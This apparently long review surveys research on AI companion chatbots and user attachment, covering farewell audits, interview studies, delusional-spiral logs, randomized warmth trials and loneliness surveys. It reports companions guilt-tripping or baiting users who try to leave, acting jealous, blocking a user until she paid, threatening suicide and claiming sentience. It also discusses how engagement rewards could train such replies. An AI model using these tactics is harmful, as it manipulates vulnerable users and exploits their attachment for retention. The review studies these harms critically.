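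Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. The researchers asked participants how they had felt just after Jessie's reply, then used a mediation analysis to estimate how much of the reply's effect passed through each feeling. A feeling can explain the effect only if the reply changed it and people who felt it more also stayed longer. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, curiosity averaged about 68 out of 100 after the hint and 51 after a neutral goodbye, while enjoyment averaged about 57 after both. The hint worked equally well after five-minute and 15-minute conversations.

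Anger, by contrast, accounted for extra messages and words but not for extra time, which is consistent with people writing a quick objection and leaving. One participant asked, "Are you threatening me?" Others replied out of politeness. In a sample of 250 conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, about three-quarters of participants said again that they wanted to go. A chatbot trained with a reward for getting another message would be rewarded for all of these replies.

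The evidence on feelings is weaker than the evidence on behaviour. Participants rated their feelings after the whole conversation, so those who had stayed may have inferred from staying that they had been curious. They also said goodbye because they were told to, not because they needed to leave, which probably made it easier to keep them talking.

Tactics that used physical restraint or expressed hurt at being abandoned made people more inclined to quit the app, warn others about it and support suing the company. The hint had no significant effect on any of these, although people rated it as more manipulative than a neutral goodbye. Because the hint also held people longest, a company that watched only for complaints and cancellations would have little reason to remove it. People were judging an imaginary app after one exchange, so a real company's losses could be larger or smaller.

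### Do the farewells pass the four tests?

The companies have a commercial incentive, since most of these apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising. Carroll and colleagues' test, however, concerns the reward used in training, which is public for only a few of the apps. Chai's reward meets the test because it favored replies that kept users writing.

The audit cannot establish intent, because it recorded only one reply to each goodbye. A longer test could show whether the companion switches from guilt to curiosity when the user declines to stay, and whether it settles on whichever tactic works with that user.

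Some tactics are more covert than others. A character who grabs the user's arm does so openly, so "coercion" describes the attempt better than "manipulation". When a companion uses a hint as bait, the user can see the bait but cannot tell whether the companion has anything to reveal or why the message arrived at that moment.

People can also feel pressure without knowing where it comes from. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (Yun, Taranova and Wang, 2026), 22 adults spent a month talking with a companion called Day. The researchers had given Day conversational strategies without telling the participants. Its persistent questions made some participants feel "pushed". When the researchers revealed the strategies and the instructions behind them, some participants felt empowered and others lost the illusion of a companion.

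Harm is the hardest test to apply. Eighty-two seconds is trivial once, but might not be if it happens every night to someone who needs sleep. De Freitas and colleagues did not follow anyone over time. The audit is good evidence that popular companions often send replies that are manipulative in the everyday sense, but much weaker evidence that the systems behind them meet the stricter tests of incentive and intent.

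### Holding on in longer relationships

Companions may also try to keep users from leaving well before they say goodbye. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* interviewed 16 people who had been in a romantic relationship with an AI when they were between 18 and 25, 13 of whom also shared excerpts from their chats. Participants described companions that proposed to them, demanded proof of love, pushed sex into ordinary conversations and became jealous of real partners.

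One woman's companion chatbot acted angry during arguments and blocked her until she won him back. The arguments used up her free daily messages, so she had to pay for more. When another woman tried to end her relationship with a character on Character.AI, he threatened to kill himself. She said this scared her too much to try such a relationship again.

The researchers call these "relationship-based deceptive patterns", meaning interface patterns that benefit the product by exploiting people's impulse to build and look after relationships. They conclude that companions are designed to retain users. The interviews and excerpts support the claim that companions retain users, but offer little evidence that this is by design, since the researchers did not study how companies built the products. The sample is also small, and participants chose which excerpts to share. Some had posted publicly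 about their relationships, so their experiences may be more intense than usual.

In *From Reliance to Overreliance*, Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2026) drew on earlier research to list 14 user behaviours that may indicate emotional overreliance and, separately, 35 kinds of harm. Three to five people then coded each of 114 conversations donated by 110 adult users of Replika and Character.AI. The team excluded purely role-play conversations because what a user says in character may not reflect how they feel.

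At least one of the 14 behaviours appeared in 63 percent of conversations, but visible harm appeared in 12 conversations, or 10.5 percent. The 63 percent is less alarming than it sounds because the most widespread behaviour was treating the companion as a genuine social partner, which included asking it about its life as a spy. Five conversations contained 61 percent of all the messages that showed overreliance.

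Some of the harm did not involve manipulation. One man told Replika that his wife was cheating on him, and when it replied by asking his name, he was furious that it was not listening. Another user felt guilty for not making more time for a companion that had expressed constant support and admiration. This case is closer to the problem in the farewell study.

The taxonomy distinguishes close bonds from harmful ones, which simple measures of use cannot do. However, it does not code the companion's behavior, and Nguyen and colleagues say their data cannot show whether overreliance caused the harm. The conversations may also miss slower effects, because half of the users with dated messages had histories covering only a few hours.

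### Romance, claims of sentience and long conversations

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* comes closer to linking particular messages with engagement. Its 19 participants had all reported psychological harm from chatbots, and their logs contained 391,562 messages. Some believed they had made scientific discoveries, such as faster-than-light travel, and others believed their chatbot had become conscious. One died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, so the study is mainly about a general assistant.

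The researchers defined 28 features of messages, such as romantic interest, and had a language model look for them. They then estimated how each feature related to the length of the rest of the conversation. In simplified form, the model is

ln(messages remaining) = a + b × feature + c × position

where "feature" is 1 if the message has the feature and 0 if not, and "position" is how far through the conversation the message comes. The remaining conversation is e^b times as long when the feature is present, so a b of 0.69 means twice as long. Messages expressing romantic interest, from either side, predicted remaining conversations more than twice as long. Claims by the chatbot to be sentient also predicted longer ones.

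This does not show that romance kept people talking. A message halfway through a 200-message conversation has 100 messages left, while one halfway through a 1,000-message conversation has 500. Comparing messages at the same relative position therefore mostly compares long conversations with short ones. Romance may lengthen conversations, long conversations may give romance time to develop, or lonely people may want both.

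Rewarding longer conversations could still make a chatbot more romantic. A reward model trained on whether users keep writing learns which replies tend to come before more messages, whether or not those replies cause them. If romantic replies usually come before long stretches of chat, the reward model may score them higher, and a policy trained on those scores would become more romantic. The same goes for claims of sentience. An A/B test could later show that conversations had not become longer, but by then the model would already have changed.

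That is an inference about what could happen. The 19 participants took part because something had gone wrong, so the pattern may not hold for ordinary users of companion apps. A language model coded the messages, and its labels agreed only moderately with those of human coders. The researchers did not examine any company's reward model.

Users started some of this. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply that it was sentient. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), a related study of 19 users, traced how delusional content passed between user and chatbot. Users affected the chatbot strongly but briefly, while its effect on them lasted longer. The strongest influence was that of the chatbot's earlier messages on its later ones.

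This last result suggests one way a chatbot could keep up a delusion without any reward for it. In a long conversation, the model wrote much of the text it is continuing, so once it has said that it is conscious, saying so again is consistent with that text.

### Four possible causes

A clingy reply could come from the training reward, the persona prompt, fiction the model learned to imitate, or a script written into the product. These explanations make different predictions.

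| Possible cause | What it predicts |
| --- | --- |
| Reward | Clinging increases during reward training even when the prompt stays the same, and the tactics that earn most reward increase most |
| Persona prompt | Clinging varies between characters on the same app and mostly disappears with a neutral prompt |
| Imitation of fiction | A model clings before any reward training if the prompt casts it as a lover |
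| Product script | Similar messages arrive at set times or after set events, whichever model is running |

Williams and colleagues' simulations showed that training on user feedback can produce manipulation, so reward is a plausible cause. But the farewell audit doesn't fit a simple version of this explanation well. Chai, which has published the clearest account of rewarding continued conversation, had the lowest rate of manipulation among the five commercial apps. Complaints about leaving too soon were the most common tactic in the audit but among the least effective in the experiment. If training had selected replies that kept people after a goodbye, hints should have been more common than these complaints because they worked better.

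Neither point rules out reward as a cause. The researchers accessed Chai through an API, which may not behave exactly like the app, and Chai may have changed its rewards since 2023. Companies may also reward something other than length. For example, a judge that gives high scores for emotional expression could score a hurt goodbye above a neutral one, even if the number of later messages didn't affect the score.

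Persona prompts clearly explain some cases. Another user created the character who threatened suicide, basing it on a mentally ill character from a book that the woman had not read. The farewell audit used randomly picked popular characters on PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, so its figures for those apps partly reflect what the characters' creators wrote. Day is further evidence that instructions can produce persistence. Character creators are less likely to explain Replika's 31 percent, because Replika gives each user a single companion, though the company may have written its own prompt.

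Imitation is the simplest explanation for much of the language. Carroll and colleagues point out that novels and internet text contain plenty of manipulation, which a model can learn in pre-training and reproduce in response to a suitable prompt. One audited reply put "Grabs you by the arm" between asterisks, a common way to write actions in online role-play. Lovers in fiction also usually make a scene when they part. Imitation could also explain why participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* described similar behaviour from ChatGPT and from dedicated companions.

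Product features can turn any of this into pressure on users. One participant was visiting her real boyfriend when Character.AI sent her a notification in her companion's voice, asking why she was with someone else. A model may have written the message, but a product feature sent it to her phone. The limit on free messages likewise led to a purchase during a quarrel, without any change to the model.

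These causes can also work together. Reinforcement learning can strengthen only replies the model already produces occasionally. A model might learn jealous replies from fiction, a persona prompt might make them common, and a reward might then reinforce them until they persist under milder prompts.

### What access to the models would show

Outsiders can already test different models on the same conversation. *DelusionEval* (2026) takes a similar approach, using tests built from the transcripts of 18 people who had experienced delusional spirals, and finds that current chatbots still behave in ways typical of such spirals. But comparing finished models cannot show which stage of training produced the behaviour.

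For that, researchers would need copies of one model from before and after reward training. They could repeat the farewell audit on both, with the same conversations and the same prompts. The results might look like this, with invented numbers:

| Share of clingy replies | Neutral persona | Jealous persona |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before reward training | 5% | 40% |
| After reward training | 20% | 55% |

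Here the jealous persona adds 35 percentage points and reward training adds 15. The 5 percent in the top left cell comes from neither, which suggests imitation. If reward training made no difference, both rows would be about the same. With 200 farewells in each cell, as in the original audit, a 15-point difference would be very unlikely to be due to chance.

A company may also make other changes between the two copies, such as adding safety examples. A stricter test would train the same starting model twice, once with the reward for engagement and once without, and keep everything else the same. Product scripts need a separate check of the app's code and message logs, because the model may not be involved in them.

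The easiest test needs only the reward model. Researchers could use it to score pairs of replies to the same goodbye, one plain and one clingy. If the clingy replies consistently scored higher, that would establish the incentive in Carroll and colleagues' sense, though not that the policy had acted on it. A company that trains its own companion could run this test in an afternoon. Outsiders seldom get the chance, probably because the findings could damage the company's reputation, as Carroll and colleagues note in their discussion of recommender systems.

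## What do controlled experiments show about attachment and wellbeing?

A transcript can show that someone is attached to a chatbot, but not whether the chatbot caused the attachment, because lonely people may be more likely to seek out a companion. Randomised experiments avoid this problem by assigning people at random to different chatbots or to none. If the groups then differ by more than chance would explain, the assignment is the likely cause.

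Kirk and colleagues ran the largest experiment on companion-like behaviour, with 3,534 British adults across two trials. They and the other teams who have run such experiments changed a chatbot's manner, or whether people used one at all. None of them gave people a model trained on engagement signals, so their results are only indirect evidence about training for engagement.

### Turning warmth up and down

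Kirk and colleagues wanted to change how strongly a model tried to build a relationship, in small steps, while leaving its other abilities alone. They did this with a steering vector. As a language model processes a conversation, it converts each token into a list of thousands of numbers, called activations, and updates the list layer by layer. The activations encode the meaning and tone of the text. A steering vector is another list of the same length, which researchers add at one layer:

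new activations = activations + λ × v

Here v is the steering vector and λ is the dose. If the activations were only three numbers, (0.2, −0.5, 1.0), and the vector were (0.4, 0.2, −0.1), a dose of 0.5 would change the activations to (0.4, −0.4, 0.95). A dose of −1 would change them to (−0.2, −0.7, 1.1). The later layers use the changed activations, which changes the reply.

At a dose of 0, Llama-3.1-70B behaved as usual. At +1, it joked, claimed to have emotions and experiences, confided in the user and acted as if it were invested in them. At −1, it was cold and formal.

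To find the vector, the team used language models to generate about 16,000 examples, each pairing a relationship-seeking reply with a relationship-avoiding one. They then trained the vector on these examples, using a variant of DPO that leaves the model's weights unchanged. The goal was for the vector to make the relationship-seeking reply more likely when added and less likely when subtracted.

The researchers steered the model instead of using a simpler prompt telling it to be friendly, because users can persuade a model to ignore its prompt. When they simulated requests such as "act more like a tool", prompted models moved by about four points on a ten-point scale of relationship-seeking, while the steered model moved by less than a quarter of a point. In a separate study, 297 people found the model steadily more relationship-seeking at higher doses of steering, with hardly any loss of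 coherence.

Raising the vector's dose from −1.5 to +1.5 also increased the model's score on a sycophancy test from 37 to 89 percent. The trials used a narrower range, from −1 to +1, but the warmer models were probably also more flattering, so the results can't separate the effects of warmth from those of flattery.

A fixed vector also shifts the model the same way for every user, whereas the models in Williams and colleagues' simulations learned to treat some users differently from others. Training on users' reactions might produce tactics that this vector does not contain, such as cliffhangers.

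### A month of conversations

In the main trial, 2,028 adults, chosen to match the UK census on age, gender and race, signed up to talk with the model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The trial randomly assigned each person to one of five doses (−1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1), to conversations about either personal and emotional matters or UK policy, and to a model with or without memory of their earlier conversations. About 90 percent finished.

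In the other trial, 1,506 participants used the model in a single session and answered a follow-up survey about a month later. The trial shows which effects require repeated contact.

The table gives the average difference between the relationship-seeking models (doses of 0.5 and 1) and the relationship-avoiding ones (−0.5 and −1) in the four-week trial. All answers were on scales from 0 to 100.

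| What participants rated | Difference |
| --- | --- |
| How engaging the model was | +7.4 |
| How likeable it was | +5.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness that the week's conversations were over | +6.0 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Relying on the model | +2.7 |
| Comfort in sharing personal thoughts | +2.5 |
| Likelihood of seeking AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
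| Seeing the model as a friend more than a tool | +14.5 |

These differences are between warm models and deliberately cold ones. The gap between a warm model and an ordinary assistant would presumably be smaller.

Engagement, attachment and the wish for future AI companionship all peaked at a warmth dose of about 0.5. At a dose of 1, people liked the model less and were less attached to it. Kirk and colleagues compare this drop to the "uncanny valley", the discomfort people can feel with robots that look almost human.

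### How the appeal changed over time

After the first conversation, participants rated the relationship-seeking models 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones. By the twentieth, the lead had shrunk to 4 points. Kirk and colleagues describe this as habituation, meaning that the pleasure wears off with repetition, but rising ratings of the relationship-avoiding models contributed at least as much to the change. Between the first and twentieth sessions, ratings of the relationship-seeking models fell by 3.2 points (0.17 per session), while ratings of the relationship-avoiding models rose by 3.6 points (0.19 per session).

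The shrinking lead matters for training because developers usually collect preferences from short, isolated conversations. A reward model trained on these first impressions would overestimate how much people like a warm model a month later.

Kirk and colleagues measured attachment mainly by agreement with the statement "I feel sad that my conversations with the AI are finished this week", which they call separation distress. It rose by about 2 points a week on average, and more steeply with warmer models. Most of the rise came in the last week, when participants were about to lose the model, so it may reflect the end of the study as much as a bond that grew over the month. Over the same period, participants' feeling of being connected and understood fell by 1.7 points a week, and faster with warmer models.

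Because people may not report their feelings accurately, the team also tested behaviour. At the end, they told participants that the servers would shut down and let them either say goodbye to the model or finish immediately. Saying goodbye took time and earned no extra money, but 44 percent chose to do it. Those who did had reported far more separation distress (66 points versus 36). People were about twice as likely to say goodbye after a month as after a single session, though they were not randomly assigned between the two trials.

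However, goodbyes are only weak evidence about warmth. On average, people did not say goodbye significantly more often to the relationship-seeking models than to the relationship-avoiding ones, because they also often said goodbye to the coldest model. Of the people who said goodbye to that model, 16 percent felt worse about it afterwards, compared with 2 to 3.5 percent at the other doses.

Four weeks of repeated contact with relationship-seeking models also made people more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, by 5 points on a 100-point scale. A single session had no significant effect on this belief or on the desire for AI companionship a month later.

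### Liking, wanting and the number needed to harm

Kirk and colleagues interpret these results using a distinction from addiction research between liking, the pleasure an experience gives, and wanting, the drive to seek it or keep it going. The two usually rise and fall together, but a person can want something without liking it, as when a gambler no longer enjoys the machines and still can't stay away.

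The team measured liking by the daily ratings of how engaging and likeable the model was, and wanting by weekly separation distress. They fitted a trend line to each for every participant and sorted people by whether the lines went up or down:

| | Wanting rose | Wanting fell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Liking rose | 45.2% | 13.8% |
| Liking fell | 23.0% | 18.1% |

The 23 percent whose wanting rose while their liking fell showed what the researchers call signals of dependency formation. But wanting was more likely to rise in people whose liking rose (about 77 percent) than in those whose liking fell (56 percent).

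The researchers then asked how much relationship-seeking models added to this group. They used the number needed to harm, a measure from epidemiology of how many people must be exposed to something for one additional person to be affected:

number needed to harm = 1 / (share affected among the exposed − share affected in the comparison group)

For every 23 people given a relationship-seeking model instead of a relationship-avoiding one, one additional person had the dependency pattern. Together with the published odds ratio of 1.28, this implies that about 25.4 percent of people with relationship-seeking models had the pattern, against 21 percent with relationship-avoiding ones, a difference of 4.4 percentage points. The number was also 23 for emotional conversations compared with political ones.

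Companion chatbots usually combine a warm manner with personal conversation. When Kirk and colleagues compared people who had both with people who had neither, the number needed to harm fell to 11. Roughly 27 percent of the first group had the harmful outcome, compared with roughly 18 percent of the second.

These numbers are imprecise. A rough calculation from the published p-values gives a 95 percent confidence interval from about 11 to no effect for the estimate of 23, and from about 7 to 35 for the estimate of 11, so the evidence for the combination is much stronger.

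"Harm" is also a strong word for what the team counted. The main analysis uses only the direction of each trend, so someone whose ratings dropped slightly while their sadness rose slightly has the same pattern as someone who is miserable without the chatbot. The pattern is a plausible early sign of dependency, but participants could be counted without having lost sleep, friends or money.

### Effects on wellbeing

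Before and after the four weeks, participants completed standard questionnaires on depression and anxiety, general wellbeing, loneliness and social connection. The team combined the answers into one score for emotional health and one for social health. They reported differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much scores vary between people. A difference of 0.2 SD is usually considered small.

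Relationship-seeking models had no detectable effect on scores for emotional health (0.00 SD, 95 percent confidence interval −0.05 to 0.05) or social health (0.04 SD, −0.02 to 0.10). The narrow intervals make even a small average benefit or harm from warmth unlikely over a month, but the averages could hide serious harm to a few people.

Right after talking with a relationship-seeking model, people felt better by about 2.5 points out of 100 than after talking with a relationship-avoiding one. This advantage shrank over the month.

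People who discussed their emotions with the model for a month ended up with slightly worse emotional health (by 0.06 SD) than those who discussed policy. The policy group was better off than people who had used the model only once, while the emotions group was no worse off. Kirk and colleagues suggest that emotional conversations may have deprived people of a benefit they could have had from other topics, rather than harming them directly. That explanation is tentative because it relies on comparing the two trials, which recruited participants separately.

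Participants noticed when the model remembered them, but memory made no difference to their health or to how engaging they found the model. Relationship-seeking models seemed to participants to remember them better, even when the models had no memory of earlier conversations.

### Where released models fall on the scale

Kirk and colleagues also tested 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 by companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Each model answered 100 prompts, and GPT-4.1 scored the replies for relationship-seeking from 1 to 10. The scores rose by an average of 0.95 points a year.

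The median model from 2025 scored about the same as the steered Llama at a dose of 0.28, which is more than half the dose at which attachment peaked (0.5). A companion app that adds an affectionate persona prompt to an ordinary assistant could easily score higher.

The trend does not show why models became more relationship-seeking. The researchers suggest that the cause is training on short-term preferences, which is reasonable, but developers may also have deliberately made their assistants friendlier.

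### The OpenAI and MIT trial

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes another four-week trial, run by OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with the chatbot. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to have personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations.

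The researchers measured loneliness, time with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. According to *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a companion report on the same trial, the researchers registered their questions in advance, and participants received $100 for finishing.

The randomised part of the trial found no significant effect on any of the four outcomes. An engaging voice did not make people significantly more dependent than text did, and personal conversations did not make them significantly less lonely than other kinds of conversation. However, if the groups were equal, about 327 people used each mode, and a comparison between groups of that size can easily miss an effect as small as 0.1 SD.

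The trial's best-known finding is that people who used the chatbot more had worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. Participants chose how much extra time to spend with it rather than being randomly assigned an amount, so heavy use may have made them lonelier, or lonely people may have used it more. Fang and colleagues also found that people who trusted the chatbot more and felt more drawn to it were more dependent on it, but the direction of cause is unclear there too.

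Kirk and colleagues found an effect on attachment, but this trial found none on dependence. One likely reason is that a steering vector that runs from cold to very warm changes a chatbot more than a voice does. The studies also used different measures, and feeling sad at the end of a week's conversations is much milder than emotional dependence.

### Experiments on loneliness

*AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (De Freitas, Uguralp and colleagues, 2024) reports the most favourable results. Its lead author also led the study of manipulative farewells. In one experiment, people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot companion, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. The researchers told another group that the chatbot was human and kept only those who believed it.

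Loneliness on a 100-point scale fell from 33.5 to 26.8 (0.25 SD) among people who talked to the chatbot and from 38.4 to 31.3 (0.24 SD) among those who talked to a stranger. Watching YouTube made no significant difference, and people who did nothing became lonelier. The chatbot seems to have worked about as well as a stranger, but only 54 people talked to the chatbot and 46 to a person, too few to establish that the two are equal. The researchers excluded about half of their recruits for failing a comprehension check, though the results held when those people were included.

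A second experiment lasted a week. One group talked with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes a day, and the other only reported how lonely they felt. Averaged over the week, the companion group's loneliness after a conversation was about 6 points lower than before it and about 5.5 points lower than the other group's that day.

The chatbot gave people a daily lift, but the gap in loneliness between the groups did not widen over time. Loneliness fell gradually in both groups, perhaps because the regular check-ins felt supportive. More people dropped out of the chatbot group (23 percent, compared with 14 percent in the other group), but the result held in several checks that accounted for dropout.

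De Freitas and colleagues then tested which features of the companion reduced loneliness by giving the same model three different prompts. Loneliness fell by 8.7 points with a caring companion and 2.1 points with an unemotional assistant, but did not fall with a bot that could only do simple tasks such as converting units. Participants rated how heard they felt at 71, 25 and 12 out of 100, respectively. Feeling heard statistically accounted for much more of the companion's advantage than its perceived competence did. A warm manner therefore appears to relieve loneliness, at least for a few minutes.

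Longer trials have been less encouraging. *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot* (Li, Folk and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-week trial in which 296 first-semester university students texted a fellow student, chatted with a supportive bot called Sam, or wrote a one-sentence journal entry every day. Only those who texted another student became less lonely, according to the university's own account, UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026). Their loneliness fell by about nine percent, according to 404 Media's *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*. Students who chatted with Sam did no better than those who kept a journal.

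The comparison may have favoured the human partners. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review, notes that the students had met briefly in person before texting, and that it is unclear whether Sam remembered earlier conversations. A fellow student can also become a friend or introduce someone to other people, but that is a real advantage of human company, not a flaw in the experiment.

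*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) compared people who used a companion chatbot with people who played word games, for at least ten minutes on most days over 21 days. The chatbot had no significant effect on loneliness, social health or relationships. Chatbot users reported a stronger desire to connect with others than the word-game group on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21.

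Participants who saw the chatbot as more human-like thought it had affected their relationships more. Guingrich and Graziano suggest that this perception is how chatbots influence people's social lives. But they did not assign people to see the chatbot as human-like, and the participants who saw it that way also tended to want more social connection.

### What happens when people give up AI

Researchers can also study a chatbot's effects by taking it away. In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day and paid them to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day. They used software to block more than 30 assistants.

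The two-week group became 0.10 SD less lonely than the one-day group. They also met more people in person and felt more supported. Two weeks after the experiment ended, the difference in loneliness was 0.16 SD, though only 442 people answered the follow-up survey. Mood and broader wellbeing did not change significantly.

Companionship is an unlikely explanation, because 84 percent of participants used ChatGPT mostly for productivity. Some said they had started asking friends, relatives or colleagues for help instead of ChatGPT. The benefit was larger for participants who had been using ChatGPT for longer, but not for those who used it for more hours a day.

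Zhao and colleagues' results are decent evidence that an assistant can replace small contacts with other people without anyone intending it. The effect is small, though, and participants knew what they had given up, so some may have made a special effort to see people. It is also unclear whether the result applies to companion chatbots. People who use one for company might gain more from giving it up, or might just miss it.

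### Why the results differ

| Study | Sample and length | Comparison | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| De Freitas and colleagues, single session | 227 people, 15 minutes | A person, YouTube or doing nothing | Loneliness fell 0.25 SD with the chatbot and 0.24 SD with a person |
| De Freitas and colleagues, one week | 676 people, 15 minutes a day | Only reporting loneliness | About 5.5 points out of 100 less lonely after chatting |
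| De Freitas and colleagues, three chatbots | 1,381 people, 15 minutes | Unemotional assistant or limited bot | Companion reduced loneliness more, by 0.38 and 0.50 SD |
| Li and colleagues | 296 students, two weeks | A fellow student or a journal | Chatbot no better than the journal; about 9% less loneliness with a student |
| Guingrich and Graziano | Ten minutes a day, 21 days | Word games | No significant effect on loneliness |
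| Fang and colleagues | 981 people, four weeks | Text or voice, and different topics | No significant effects |
| Kirk and colleagues | 2,028 people, four weeks | Relationship-avoiding models | Separation distress 6 points higher; emotional health 0.00 SD different |
| Zhao and colleagues | 625 people, two weeks | Giving up AI for one day | Loneliness 0.10 SD lower without AI |

Much of the disagreement comes from when researchers measured the effects. De Freitas and colleagues measured loneliness minutes after a conversation, while the longer trials mostly measured it after weeks, so both results can be true. Kirk and colleagues found better mood after conversations but no change in health after a month. The psychology news site PsyPost reports the same pattern for Sam, which eased students' negative moods right after a chat but did not make them less lonely over two weeks.

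The results also depend on what the chatbot is compared with. Sitting alone for 15 minutes without a phone makes people lonelier, so almost any activity looks good by comparison. A chatbot looks less beneficial when compared with a fellow student, or even a pleasant word game. Every group in the two four-week trials used a chatbot, so those trials can show whether one kind of chatbot is better than another, but not whether people would be better off without one.

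Nearly all these participants were also paid to take part. Kirk and colleagues paid £12 an hour plus bonuses for completing each week, and fixed when people talked and for roughly how long. The fixed schedule kept the groups comparable, but how much people wanted the chatbot could be measured only through survey answers and whether they chose to say goodbye. People using a real app can talk all night if they want more or delete it if they are bored. People who seek out a companion because they are lonely may also react differently from people who sign up for a study, so the trials' average results could understate or overstate the effects on lonely users.

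## What is known about heavy and long-term users?

Researchers study heavy and long-term companion users through surveys, repeated questionnaires, interviews, donated chats and Reddit posts. These methods reach much heavier users than trials with paid volunteers, which last a few weeks and cannot show the effects of talking to the same companion every night for two years. But researchers did not assign these people to use a companion, so the evidence about what the companion caused is weaker.

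### Companionship and wellbeing on Character.AI

*The Rise of AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,131 American adults who had used Character.AI for more than a month, about half of them for over a year. Of those surveyed, 237 also donated a total of 4,664 chats. *Nature Human Behaviour* has since published the study.

Only 11.8 percent of participants chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, but 51 percent used words such as "friend" or "romantic partner" to describe their relationship with the chatbot they used most. Emotional support came up in 80 percent of the donated chats and romantic role-play in 68 percent. Some of this role-play is fiction, so it does not by itself show that the user is attached to the character.

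The team measured wellbeing with six questions about life satisfaction, good and bad feelings, loneliness, social support and belonging. People who used chatbots mainly for companionship scored 0.48 points lower than people who used them equally intensely for other reasons. When the team went by users' own descriptions of the relationship, the gap was 0.32. (The paper calls these coefficients standardised, but its intercept of 4.57 suggests that wellbeing is in the questionnaire's own points.)

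Zhang and colleagues also report that the gap was wider among people who used chatbots more intensely or disclosed more to them. The table shows estimates calculated from their coefficients, relative to an average user who has other reasons for chatting. "Low" and "high" are one standard deviation below and above the average.

| | Low | Average | High |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intensity of use, other users | −0.30 | 0 | +0.30 |
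| Intensity of use, companionship users | −0.39 | −0.40 | −0.41 |
| Self-disclosure, other users | −0.08 | 0 | +0.08 |
| Self-disclosure, companionship users | +0.02 | −0.28 | −0.58 |

Heavy companionship users were no worse off than light ones. The wellbeing gap between companionship users and other users widened with heavier use only because heavier use went with higher wellbeing among the other users. Companionship users who disclosed little about themselves were about as well off as other users, but those who disclosed a lot were clearly worse off. Both patterns rest on the roughly 130 people who chose companionship as their main reason for using chatbots, and neither was statistically significant when the team identified companionship use in other ways.

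A survey taken at one moment cannot show whether low wellbeing came before or after companion chatbot use. People in distress have more to disclose, and 61 percent of the conversations with high self-disclosure involved emotional distress and 18 percent involved suicidal thoughts. The wellbeing score also includes loneliness and social support, so someone who downloads a companion because they have nobody to talk to starts with a low score.

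People with few close friends and relatives were slightly more likely to seek companionship from chatbots, but the chatbots did not seem to make up for the lack of close relationships. Low social support was linked to low wellbeing about as strongly among people who used chatbots for companionship as among those who did not.

In a Stanford paper on AI companions, heavier use went with higher wellbeing in general, and the link was stronger among people with few close ties (0.36 points per standard deviation of use) than among people with many (0.14). Stanford HAI's summary of the paper, *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026), instead links intense use among people with small networks to poor wellbeing.

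### Following people for a year

Surveying the same people repeatedly gives better evidence about whether chatbot use leads to loneliness or the reverse. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn, who also worked on the trial that compared a supportive chatbot with a fellow student, surveyed adults in Britain, the United States, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds* (Hedrih, 2026) reports that 2,149 people answered at least one survey and 979 answered all four. Between 26 and 30 percent used chatbots socially at any given time, including for advice on life decisions.

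In simplified form, a panel like this estimates two equations:

isolation now = a × isolation four months ago + b × chatbot use four months ago

chatbot use now = c × chatbot use four months ago + d × isolation four months ago

If b is above zero, people who used chatbots more became more isolated than their earlier isolation would predict. If d is above zero, isolated people went on to use chatbots more. Both can be true, in which case chatbot use and isolation would reinforce each other.

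When Folk and Dunn measured emotional isolation with a single question, they found that isolation predicted later chatbot use and that chatbot use predicted later isolation. When they used a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected still used chatbots more later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

The first direction, from loneliness to chatbots, is better supported because it appeared with both measures. The other direction is less certain partly because a single question measures isolation imprecisely. If the question misses some of a person's isolation in March, and that person also uses chatbots a lot, chatbot use will seem to predict the isolation that shows up in July. A panel study also cannot rule out that another change during the year, such as a depressive episode, explains the result, although Folk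 and Dunn did account for breakups, moves and other major events. They call their analyses exploratory and urge caution.

*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes a meta-analysis in which Dong and colleagues combined 21 papers and found links in both directions between chatbot use and loneliness. But good long-term data are rare. Pi and Hunter reviewed 17 studies of companions, most of them labelled longitudinal, and according to RC Trust's *Only time will tell*, few tracked how behaviour or wellbeing changed over time.

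### Roles and types of compulsive use

Some users say outright that they are addicted. Shen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction*, analysed 334 Reddit posts and comments about compulsive chatbot use. The "genie" of the title is a chatbot's ability to give people exactly what they want with almost no effort. The researchers sorted the accounts into three types:

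- Escapist role-play, in which users become absorbed in a fictional world and may come to prefer it to their own lives.
- Pseudosocial companionship, in which the chatbot serves as a friend or partner.
- "Epistemic rabbit holes", in which users cannot stop asking questions and looking things up.

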